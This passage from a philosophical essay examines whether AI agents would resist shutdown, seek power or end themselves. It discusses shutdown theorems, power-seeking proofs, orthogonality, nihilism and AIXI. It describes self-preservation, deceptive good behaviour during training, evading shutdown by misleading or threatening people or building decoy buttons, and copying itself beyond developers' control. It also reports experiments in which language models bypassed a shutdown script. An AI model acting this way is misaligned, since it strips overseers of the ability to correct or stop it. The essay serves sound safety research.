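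These results don't rule out a competent agent that doesn't interfere with its shutdown button. Thornley has explored agents that can't compare every pair of options, so they have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if one is made slightly better. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents of roughly this kind to collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to show almost no tendency to lengthen or shorten their runs, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they got. Thorstad objects that such agents pass up easy chances to do more good by running for longer. Still, they show that an agent can be competent without resisting shutdown, at least on a small grid.

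### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad doesn't dispute Thornley's proof, but argues that it leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. His dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but prefers to drop them when he tells it to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running in general, but prefer to shut down if someone asks it to.

A request to stop could change an AI's preference by giving it new information. Suppose that continuing to run is worth 5 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to a catastrophe, while being off is worth 0. If the AI thinks there is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, continuing is worth about 4, so it prefers to run. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 5%, continuing is worth about −45, so it prefers to be off. An AI could reason this way and still satisfy all six of Thornley's conditions.

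A request could also matter to an AI that cares about what people want. Such an AI would care whether it obeyed or defied the request, even if the consequences were otherwise the same. It would therefore violate Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

Both arguments are good for an AI that shares enough of our values, but much weaker for one that doesn't. If an AI wanted only paperclips, it could infer from a request to stop that people disliked its plan, but not that the plan would produce fewer paperclips. Even an AI that cared about people could decide that its operators had made a mistake, especially if it knew far more than they did. And many requests to stop have nothing to do with danger. A company might switch off an AI because it costs too much to run or because a newer model is ready, and neither reason is evidence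 that continuing would be a disaster.

Thornley considers training an AI to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but doubts that anyone could be confident the training had worked. Developers might reward an agent for not blocking the button, but it could still avoid shutdown by hiding behaviour that people would object to, misleading or threatening them, building a decoy button, or creating versions of itself that ignored the real one. Training against some of these methods might make the agent averse only to those methods. Or the aversion might be general but too weak, lasting throughout training but giving way when the agent found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

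Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if the AI were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who told it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. He is right that imperfect obedience is very different from indifference to human survival. But Thornley is mostly asking whether we could be confident that a powerful AI would accept shutdown, while Thorstad is asking whether we have good reason to think it would refuse in a catastrophic case. The answer to both questions could be no. Some language models have already bypassed a shutdown script in experiments, which is a reason for caution but is far from the catastrophic case.

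### Counting the goals that favour being off

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to show that most goals give an agent reason to keep running. In one example from their paper, which Thorstad explains, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, whereas shutting down leads to a single state that it can never leave. If every state is assigned a reward, most ways of shuffling those rewards among the states make one of the rooms a better choice than shutting down, because the rooms contain more states where a high reward could land.

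But developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take training into account by considering only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Usually, more than one goal fits. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fitted this training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

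Krakovna and Kramar imagine a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. During training, the agent never visited any of the states it can reach from there, so its training doesn't limit how it values them. If we shuffle the rewards of those states, the result still fits the training perfectly.

They then compare the off state with a recurrent state, which the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects the reward for being off only once, but collects the recurrent state's reward on every visit. If it can remain in the recurrent state forever and values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's, that reward counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 times.

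If a reward function gives 5 for being off and 0.3 for each visit to the recurrent state, shutting down is worth 5 and staying on is worth 3, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.3 and staying on is worth 50, so the agent stays on. This swap always turns a reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, but it often doesn't do the reverse. With 1 for being off and 2 for each visit to the recurrent state, the agent stays on both before the swap (20 against 1) and after it (10 against 2).

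If there are n such recurrent states, we can make n different swaps, so at least n reward functions favour staying on for each one that favours shutting down. With nine recurrent states, at least 90% of the functions favour staying on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training and conclude that it would probably avoid shutdown.

The proof makes several simplifying assumptions. One of them, that no state has a negative reward, is particularly important for the self-termination hypothesis. When rewards are negative, a state that counts ten times is ten times as bad. If being off has a reward of −5 and the recurrent state has a reward of −1, the agent shuts down, because −5 is better than −10. Swapping the two rewards makes it prefer shutdown even more strongly (−1 against −50). The proof therefore supports the view that an AI with something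 to gain by running would resist shutdown, but it doesn't cover a machine for which every moment of running is unpleasant, which is the kind Ambler has in mind.

### Does training constrain behaviour in new situations?

Thorstad rejects the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake. You could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children, or walk away. You have never been in this situation, but the number of bad options hardly affects whether you will walk away, because you learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. An AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one either. Similarly, an AI that has learned to stop when asked in familiar situations might well do so in unfamiliar ones.

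This is a strong objection to the 90% figure, since modern AI systems clearly apply what they have learned to new cases. But they can do this and still have learned the wrong lesson. The CoinRun agent competently applied its training to a new case, but it had learned to reach the end of the level. Thorstad answers that examples like this often depend on very simple systems, and that a language model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake. It seems right that such a model would understand what we want, but it is less clear that it would also pursue it.

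Whether an agent still shuts down in a new situation also depends on how different that situation is. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies agents that reliably shut down in one setting and then face a slightly different one. For agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function, it proves that a small enough change barely increases the average time until shutdown. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like being off but can later be left. If the new setting contains such a state, even a tiny change can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does.

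*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a different reason for distrusting good behaviour in training. It argues that an AI with misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers would not want it to have, would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, so training would strengthen the misaligned goals behind its good behaviour. Once the AI recognised that training was over, it could seek power more directly. If this is right, we couldn't tell such an AI from a trustworthy one by its training record alone. However, the argument assumes the AI already has misaligned goals, so it explains how they could survive training better than why we should expect them.

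### Goals chosen at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligence if we knew nothing about what it wanted. He treats its desires as random, with each possible outcome getting a value independent of the others. In a single choice between two actions, it is then equally likely to prefer either one, so it would have a 50% chance of preferring to stay on for good over shutting down for good. This is far below the 90% in the example with nine recurrent states.

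Gallow finds a bias towards actions with more predictable results when there are three or more options. This doesn't obviously favour survival. He suggests that protecting the life of a highly novel and disruptive superintelligence might leave more to chance than ending it. He also finds that a series of choices brings biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that offer more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

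A simple example helps explain why his results differ from Krakovna and Kramar's. Suppose that shutting down leads to one possible future, and that staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If all ten have random values, the best one is among the nine 90% of the time, so the agent will usually stay on. But if the agent can't choose, and staying on leads to one of the nine by chance, it must compare the value of one future with the average value of nine, and either is equally likely to be higher. Staying on helps an agent with random goals only to the extent that it can control what happens next.

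Both effects are present in most realistic decisions. In an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow said that plans which keep options open have an advantage because there are more of them and a disadvantage because they are less predictable, and that he had no idea which would outweigh the other in a given case. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which uses instrumental convergence only as supporting evidence, replies that Gallow still finds biases towards preserving desires and keeping choices open. He does find them, but such biases can be very small.

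Counting options also gives strange results unless we decide which ones count as different. Thorstad imagines replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which an agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so we could make AI safe by adding enough harmless states. If we reply that a sensible agent would see these states as more or less the same, we can no longer infer much from the fact that being off is only one state. A defender of the counting argument can still argue that the futures open to a running AI differ in ways it would care about, but this requires assumptions about its goals.

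### From resisting shutdown to taking over

Resisting shutdown, seeking power, and subjugating or destroying humanity need increasingly strong assumptions, and an argument for the first doesn't establish the others.

An AI that resists shutdown would seek power only if taking power were a better way to avoid shutdown than the alternatives, or if it wanted power for some other purpose. The coffee robot could avoid shutdown by locking a door for ten minutes, so it would have no use for a power station. An AI that expected people to keep trying to switch it off for years would have a much better reason to secure its own electricity and computers. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

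The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because they define power roughly as an agent's ability to achieve whatever goals it might have. As Thorstad points out, an agent could seek power in this sense to be better placed to save the whales. That wouldn't necessarily take anything away from people.

Seeking power leads to resisting shutdown much more reliably than the reverse. Gunter and colleagues note that almost any AI that seeks power will avoid shutdown, because it has no power if it can't act. They also argue that a power-seeking AI that didn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, since people could switch it off once they noticed. Resistance to shutdown is therefore worrying even in an AI that seeks nothing else from people, because it makes every other fault harder to correct.

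A misaligned AI that would benefit from more power could still cooperate with people, because they build its hardware, supply its electricity and repair it when it breaks. Bostrom suggests that an agent might even make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be more willing to deal with it. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

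An AI could also avoid people by copying itself to computers outside its developers' control and working quietly on its own projects. This would be a serious act against human control, but it wouldn't require hurting anyone. Whether the AI could keep avoiding people would depend on how many resources it wanted and how hard people looked for it. It might stay hidden indefinitely if it needed only a few computers, but if it needed more and more energy, it would eventually compete with people for it.

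Suppose complete control is worth 1 to the AI, a failed takeover attempt is worth 0, and peaceful coexistence is worth some value c in between. If the AI cares about nothing else, an attempt is worthwhile only if its probability of success is greater than c. An AI that wanted to prove a particular theorem might get almost everything it wanted through coexistence. If c were 0.99, it would need a better than 99% chance of success. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might get only a millionth as many through coexistence as through complete control, so even a 1% chance would be enough.

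The comparison changes as the AI becomes more capable, because its chance of success rises. Like the pi machine, an AI might cooperate for years and then stop once it expected to win a fight. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion through formal analysis. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may have limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

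This calculation leaves out any concern the AI has for people. Almost any AI will be misaligned to some degree, and Thorstad gives the example of one that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. We should expect a takeover only if the misalignment is much worse. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. Or it might give that harm considerable weight but care so much about another goal that what it could achieve would outweigh the harm.

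In Russell's example of how this could happen, someone tells a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more medical trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older language model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that we shouldn't assume a superintelligence would interpret its instructions so crudely. His test is good evidence that even a fairly modest AI can understand why the plan is wrong, but weaker evidence about what a powerful AI would do, because the model didn't have to give up anything to refuse the plan in conversation.

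Even an AI that took control wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. We should expect it to kill people only if they were a threat to it, it wanted the resources they live on, or its projects would make the Earth uninhabitable and it didn't care. Once it had secured its position, it would have little to fear from people, so the danger would come mostly from goals that could always use more matter and energy, such as making paperclips or calculating digits of pi.

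Thorstad also considers what an AI would do if its only choices were to disempower humanity or remove itself. He thinks a superintelligence with imperfect training and moral learning could still reliably conclude that removing itself was better. As long as it gave enough weight to what would happen to people if it stayed, it could reach that conclusion without being bored or miserable, or finding its existence futile.

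## Whether judging the world worthless would move an AI to act

Thorstad's superintelligence removes itself because it cares what would happen to people if it stayed. But an AI could form a low opinion of the human world without caring about people at all, just as a historian can conclude that a vanished empire was a disaster for everyone in it without being moved to do anything. The self-termination hypothesis depends on the AI's judgment affecting what it does, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a judgment can do that by itself.

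### Belief, desire and orthogonality

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A superintelligence's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complex goal in memory, and a highly intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid would soon lose its intelligence.

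The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Hume thought that beliefs about good and bad work the same way. On his view, an AI that believed, on excellent grounds, that the human world is worthless would do nothing about it unless it also wanted worthless things to end or wanted no part in them.

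If orthogonality holds, a low opinion of humanity would change an AI's behaviour only if its goals made that opinion relevant. Suppose the pi machine reads all of human history and concludes that civilisation isn't worth continuing. It might use this conclusion to predict how people will treat it, but otherwise it would go on calculating. An AI whose goal was to reduce suffering, or to do whatever is morally right, would respond very differently.

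An AI could plausibly have a goal like that. Bostrom notes that an agent could have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the type of agent that acts from compassion. Developers who wanted an AI to be good, and not just obedient, might build one that acts on its own best judgement of what is good. Its verdict on the world would then strongly influence what it did. This is consistent with Hume's view of motivation, because the AI would have both the belief and a desire to act on it.

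In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must think there is some goal G that no efficient agent could have. They must also think that a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem could not build a machine that pursued G effectively, however much it wanted to, and could not pursue G effectively itself.

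These are very strong claims. If a powerful enemy threatened to destroy humanity unless we built a superb sand-counting machine, it's hard to believe we couldn't build one. We would do it only to survive, so our own final goals would stay the same, but the machine would not need to share our reasons.

Armstrong's argument also allows for an AI that shuts itself down. Being off is a simple goal and doesn't refer to intelligence, so it passes both of his tests. If he is right, a superintelligence could want nothing except to be off. But it would want this because of how it acquired its goals, and its intelligence would only make it better at achieving them.

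*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Armstrong for arguing only against the overly strong view that every superintelligence designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. He shows at most that very few combinations of high intelligence and a goal are impossible. It doesn't follow that high intelligence is equally likely to go with any goal. For example, a chess grandmaster who has never heard of the Sicilian Defence is possible but unlikely.

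This criticism matters because the self-termination hypothesis is a claim about what is likely. Its defenders can accept that a sand-counting superintelligence is possible and still think that most superintelligences would come to reject their own existence. But they need some reason to think that intelligence makes minds more likely to do so.

### Can a value judgement motivate by itself?

Judging the world worthless might move an AI to act if intelligent agents discover what is good and bad and are motivated by what they discover. The philosopher John Danaher sets out this argument in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. According to the argument, more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral beliefs, and agents with accurate moral beliefs are motivated to act on them. Since such beliefs forbid some goals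 and require others, the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have certain final goals.

Hume's followers reject the claim that moral beliefs motivate, while moral internalists accept some version of it. Everyday experience seems to support both sides. If someone tells us that eating meat is monstrous and then orders a steak without hesitation, we wonder whether they meant it. But a person with severe depression may be sure that it would be good to visit a friend and still feel no pull to go. The depression case raises a difficulty for the self-termination hypothesis, because the machine it describes is weary and disillusioned, and weariness can stop us from acting on our judgements.

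Bostrom also has arguments that don't depend on Hume. He says that even if moral beliefs motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring moral beliefs, or have a design so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Danaher thinks the point about alien designs merely restates the orthogonality thesis. He also doubts that other desires would override moral beliefs, since a moral belief is supposed to give us a decisive reason to act.

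Danaher takes the possibility of missing beliefs more seriously in a later post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). He compares it to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution selects for survival, which false beliefs might sometimes serve better than true ones. An AI could similarly be very good at achieving its goals without having true beliefs about which goals are worth having. Danaher concludes that the matter is uncertain and that, given the danger, we should proceed as if orthogonality were true. This is sensible advice for people building AI, but it doesn't make orthogonality more probable.

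### Future Tuesdays

Critics of orthogonality often appeal to an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although he knows the agony will be just as real and will happen to him. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. The critics add that a mind far cleverer than ours would recognise that paperclips aren't worth pursuing, just as we recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

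Bostrom replies that the man may be irrational without being unintelligent, since he could still be excellent at prediction and planning. Danaher calls this a dubious definitional game. He suspects that anyone very good at planning could not stay indifferent to future Tuesdays.

On Monday, the man in the example would accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he would desperately want to reverse the trade. Danaher may be right that a good planner would notice he kept regretting his arrangements and would have a reason to change. However, he could change either by starting to care about Tuesdays in advance or by ceasing to care about pain on Tuesdays even while he felt it. The second change would make him perfectly consistent but even stranger. An agent that plans well has a reason to make its goals consistent, but many different sets of goals are consistent.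 A superintelligence could remove every inconsistency from its goals and still have the goal of counting sand.

### Could a superintelligence question its own goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. These people expect an AI to escape human control because it has general intelligence, like ours but much greater. But when they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

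Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. According to the usual argument, it could work out that it can't win if it is off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but apparently never that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no good reason why its thinking should stop there. It seems odd that a machine could master moral philosophy well enough to manipulate us but never apply any of it to its own goals.

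Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could certainly think about such claims but might not conclude that they were true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" simply means "leading to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it is false when both lead to the same number of wins, so a machine that understood the claim would reject it.

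An AI could mean something else by "better", but it would need a standard for comparing goals, and Häggström thinks it would use the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser, for example, might switch to the goal of preserving ecosystems for the sake of paperclips. It might do this if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it could find, but offered to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser agreed to switch.

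The same reasoning applies to an AI that asks whether its existence is worthwhile. The pi machine could find its existence futile only if it cared about some standard other than decimals.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. This reply makes his view true by definition, so it doesn't help predict whether developers will build an AI with the first kind of goal or the second. He concedes that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal.

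People seem to be more like the AI that can find something worthier. Häggström suggests that this is because we don't know clearly what our final goals are, if we have any. Language models may be similar, since training on a huge variety of text and tasks is unlikely to give them a single, clear goal. If so, reflection could change what they pursue. But when people reconsider a goal, they usually weigh it against other things they care about, as when someone gives up a career to spend more time with their children. An AI that reflected in this way would reject its existence only if something it cared about gave it a reason to.

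### What would follow if orthogonality failed

Häggström points out that moral truth could override an AI's goals only if objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts, and Häggström is sceptical, though he thinks we should give the combination some probability.

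Even if all three were true, we would still need to know what the moral truth was. Many critics of orthogonality expect that a superintelligence would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and suffering is worth preventing. If they are right, the machine would have many reasons to act, which counts against the idea that it would find existence futile.

Moral truth might also be very bad for us. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so all that ultimately matters is maximising pleasure and minimising suffering. An AI acting on this view might turn as much matter as it could, including our bodies, into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, although they don't advocate it. If orthogonality fails,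 what an AI does depends on what its intelligence leads it to conclude about value, and a conclusion that favoured self-termination would be only one possibility among many.

Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of picturing an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. If orthogonality holds, the path could settle almost anywhere, while the Tall Order would make every path end at the same point. Paths might also settle in a limited number of places, depending on where they start, or a path might never settle.

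An AI whose goals drift at random might eventually shut itself down without any insight into what is valuable. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that it comes to want to be off and succeeds in shutting itself down permanently. Its chance of still running after a century is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Even a brief wish to be off could be final, because an AI that has ended itself can't change its mind later.

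But the same is true of other irreversible acts. If the AI also had a 1% chance each year of wanting to seize permanent control and succeeding, it would be just as likely to do that first. Random drift therefore gives some reason to expect that an AI will eventually do something irreversible, but none to expect self-termination in particular. An AI that was good at protecting its goals might also prevent them from drifting.

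### If nothing matters

An AI might conclude that the world is bad or that nothing matters. People in despair sometimes say both, but the two judgments are incompatible. If the world is bad, some alternatives would be better, which can give an agent a reason to act. An AI that thought the world contained too much suffering would still have to decide whether to leave the world or change it. If nothing matters, suffering doesn't matter either, and no alternative would be better than any other.

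Danaher suggests that intelligence might lead agents to nihilism, the view that nothing has value. Education teaches people to question their assumptions, and someone who keeps doing this may come to see all their desires and projects as arbitrary. If nihilism is true, which Danaher doesn't claim, and if this becomes more obvious as intelligence increases, superintelligent agents might converge on it. He thinks a nihilistic agent couldn't have an ultimate goal, but could have any other goal and "could do pretty much anything". Its behavior would therefore be hard to predict, and we would have no particular reason to expect it to switch itself off.

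If nothing has value, being off has no value either. We could assign both running and being off a value of zero, which makes them equally good, or we could say that nihilism doesn't rank them at all. Either way, nihilism gives an AI no reason to shut itself down.

An AI that is only fairly sure nihilism is true gets no reason to act from that belief either. Suppose it is 99% confident that nothing matters, and thinks that if anything does matter, running is worth 10 and being off is worth 2. The expected value of running is then 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, compared with 0.02 for being off, so it keeps running. If it instead valued running at −10 in that case, it would shut down. In both cases, the 99% chance that nothing matters adds zero to the value of either option, so the choice depends entirely on the 1% chance that something does.

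Nihilism might still contribute to self-termination by removing an agent's reasons to put up with something unpleasant. For example, a machine might find its work tedious but continue because it thinks the work is important. If it then decided that nothing is important, it would still find the work tedious but have no reason to endure it, and so might switch itself off.

The argument from tedium is probably the most convincing way to get from nihilism to shutdown, but it isn't consistent. If the work doesn't matter because nothing does, the tedium doesn't matter either. A machine could want the tedium to stop simply because it dislikes it, without any theory of value, but it could also continue simply because it likes the work. What it does then depends on its likes and dislikes, and nihilism has little to do with it. A machine might be inconsistent, as people often are, but then its despair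 would be a failure of reasoning, and we couldn't expect it to become more common as machines became more intelligent.

### Camus and Nagel on carrying on

In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Albert Camus (1942) calls suicide the only truly serious philosophical problem, because it raises the question of whether life is worth living. He accepts that judging life not worth living can lead to action, since he sees many people die for that reason. But he adds that other people get killed for the ideas that give them a reason to live. He also warns that the most obvious causes of a suicide are generally not the most powerful ones. We should therefore be careful about treating human suicides as evidence that a philosophical conclusion alone can make a mind end itself.

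Camus takes the absurdity of life as his starting point, but he rejects suicide as a response and recommends defiance. His hero is Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push a rock up a hill for ever. Sisyphus understands that his situation is hopeless and overcomes it through scorn. Ambler's machine faces similarly endless labour, so it could agree with Camus that its existence was absurd without concluding that it should end that existence.

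Thomas Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, finds this defiance "romantic and slightly self-pitying". He also rejects some of the usual arguments that life is absurd, including the argument that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. If that is true, he replies, then nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. Even if a superintelligence could picture the distant future of the universe in great detail, this wouldn't give it a reason to stop today.

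Nagel also doubts that serving something larger than ourselves can make our lives meaningful. If we discovered that other creatures were raising us for food, he argues, we would know what we were for, but our lives would seem no more meaningful to us. An AI could be in a similar position, since it could read its developers' account of why they made it and still ask why it should care. This is a better basis than boredom for the feeling of futility in Ambler's story, because it would apply even to a machine with interesting work.

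However, Nagel thinks that all of us are in this position and that most of us carry on. In his view, life is absurd because we take our lives seriously, yet can step back and see everything we take seriously as arbitrary. A mouse's life isn't absurd, because the mouse can't step back. If it could, it would see that it was only a mouse, but it would still have to return to its "meager yet frantic life" with doubts it couldn't answer and purposes it couldn't abandon. The pi machine might likewise come to see that its interest in pi was arbitrary and carry on calculating, because seeing this wouldn't remove the interest.

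According to Nagel, something more basic than reason keeps us going. If we tried to rely entirely on reason, he thinks, our lives and beliefs would collapse, and reason couldn't restore them. Someone could argue that a superintelligence would rely entirely on reason and would therefore collapse, particularly if it lacked Metzinger's existence bias. But such a mind would lose its beliefs as well as its purposes, so it would have no more justification for believing that a shutdown command would work than for wanting it to. It might well stop functioning, but not because it had calmly decided that it was better off not existing.

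Nagel concludes that if nothing matters, "then that doesn't matter either", so we can live with irony instead of heroism or despair. The Underground Thomist, a blog, objects that if nothing matters, it makes no difference which of these we choose, and that if it does make a difference, something matters. The objection is a good one, and it applies equally to recommending that an AI shut itself down on the grounds that nothing matters.

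### An agent whose goals have lapsed

Even if nihilism gave an AI no new goals, it might weaken the ones it had. Müller and Cannon mention a superintelligence that lacks all motivation, though they question whether one could exist. If an AI did lose all its goals, it would be much more likely to stop acting than to delete itself, because permanent self-deletion takes many deliberate steps, each requiring some motivation.

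Nagel argues that people who try to rise above ordinary life through willpower and self-denial have to take themselves very seriously to make the effort, which undermines what they are trying to achieve. Someone who drifted and followed their impulses might come closer. Similarly, an AI that overcame every safeguard to erase its last backup would still care about something.

The behavior of an AI without goals would depend on its software. A chatbot might produce an empty answer, and a robot might hold its position or repeat its last movement. If the software forced the AI to choose between options that it ranked equally, it might choose at random. It could then shut down one of its processes by accident, but it would be very unlikely to complete a long plan. If erasing every copy of itself took 12 steps in order, and the AI had a one in ten chance of getting each step right, its chance of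 success on any attempt would be one in a trillion. A random attempt to seize control would be about as unlikely to succeed.

An AI might also keep its habits after losing its goals. People who become convinced that nothing matters still take aspirin for a headache. A language model can write a persuasive defence of nihilism and then help the same user with a spreadsheet. This is only weak evidence, because a model can write such a defence without believing it. But a model trained to respond helpfully to requests might continue to do so even if it didn't believe its answers mattered.

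An AI might also lose some goals and keep others. A reader's comment on Danaher's 2012 post quotes Stanisław Lem's story "Golem XIV", in which a computer explains that it has no irrevocable tasks and no feelings or pleasures to satisfy. It decides that it can only be a philosopher, and it keeps running because it is curious about what its existence is and where that existence leads.

If judging the world worthless left an AI with no motives at all, its owners would be paying for a machine that did nothing useful. They would probably switch it off. The AI wouldn't resist, because it would be indifferent to shutdown, but it wouldn't have shut itself down.

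## When an agent prefers to be off, and what it does to get there

An AI will shut itself down, rather than wait for its owners to do it, only if it prefers being off to every way of running available to it. Researchers have worked out when this happens for one idealised agent, and the conditions depend little on how intelligent the agent is.

### Death in a model of perfect intelligence

The agent, AIXI, exists only as a mathematical definition. Hutter (2012) argues in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it could be called the most intelligent agent, by a formal measure of how well an agent does across a wide range of environments. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. It starts out not knowing what world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives more weight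 to the simpler ones, and adjusts the weights as percepts come in. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but the definition lets researchers prove things about an agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan.

Some of those programs stop producing output partway through, and no general method can identify them in advance. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its next percept can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give one percept a probability of 60% and the only other possible percept 30%. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 10% as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Death here means receiving no further percepts. The agent then can't act again either, because its rule for choosing actions needs a new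 percept to respond to.

Such an agent values death at zero without being told to. It values a plan by adding up the rewards it might receive, each weighted by its probability, and after certain death the probability of receiving any reward is zero. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent would behave exactly the same way if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of zero at every step.

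They then prove two theorems about a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. Both assume that rewards stay within fixed limits and that the agent always has at least one action whose expected value isn't zero, since otherwise its choice would make no difference. If no reward is ever negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If every reward is negative and such an action is available, the agent will take it. Both results follow because death is worth zero, which is less than the agent can get by living in the first case and more in the second.

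Because the theorems cover only cases where death is certain, an agent with positive rewards might still risk its life. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the agent dies before receiving the reward. If the first step's reward counts half and each later reward counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. But if the risky action gave a reward of 4, always choosing it would have a value of 4/3, and the agent would take the risk.

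### Where zero lies

Suppose an agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards has ten steps left and gets a reward of 0.3 for each step it runs. Running for all ten steps gives a total of 3 and shutting down gives 0, so the agent keeps running. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, each step gives −0.7 and running gives a total of −7. The agent then shuts down, because shutting down still gives 0.

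Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually doesn't change which option an agent prefers. If the agent were choosing between two jobs that each lasted ten steps, subtracting 1 per step would lower both totals by 10, and the better job would still be better. Death is an exception because the subtraction stops when the agent dies. If the designers also subtract 1 for every step after death, dying scores −10 and living still scores −7, so the agent once again prefers to live.

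The agent's intelligence and its world are the same in all three cases. The only difference is whether staying on scores higher or lower than the value its designers gave death, explicitly or by default. If death counts as zero, it is the worst outcome for the agent when rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues therefore suggest that the range of rewards is, in a sense, a setting for the agent's drive to preserve itself.

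Something similar can happen in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot in a simulated maze loses one point for every step, to make it hurry. The exit is 20 steps away, and a pit that ends the run is only 3 steps away. The robot loses 20 points by walking to the exit and 3 by falling into the pit, so if it learns well, it will learn to fall into the pit. The designers could prevent this by deducting 100 points for falling in. In either case, the robot's behavior would not be evidence of how it feels about mazes.
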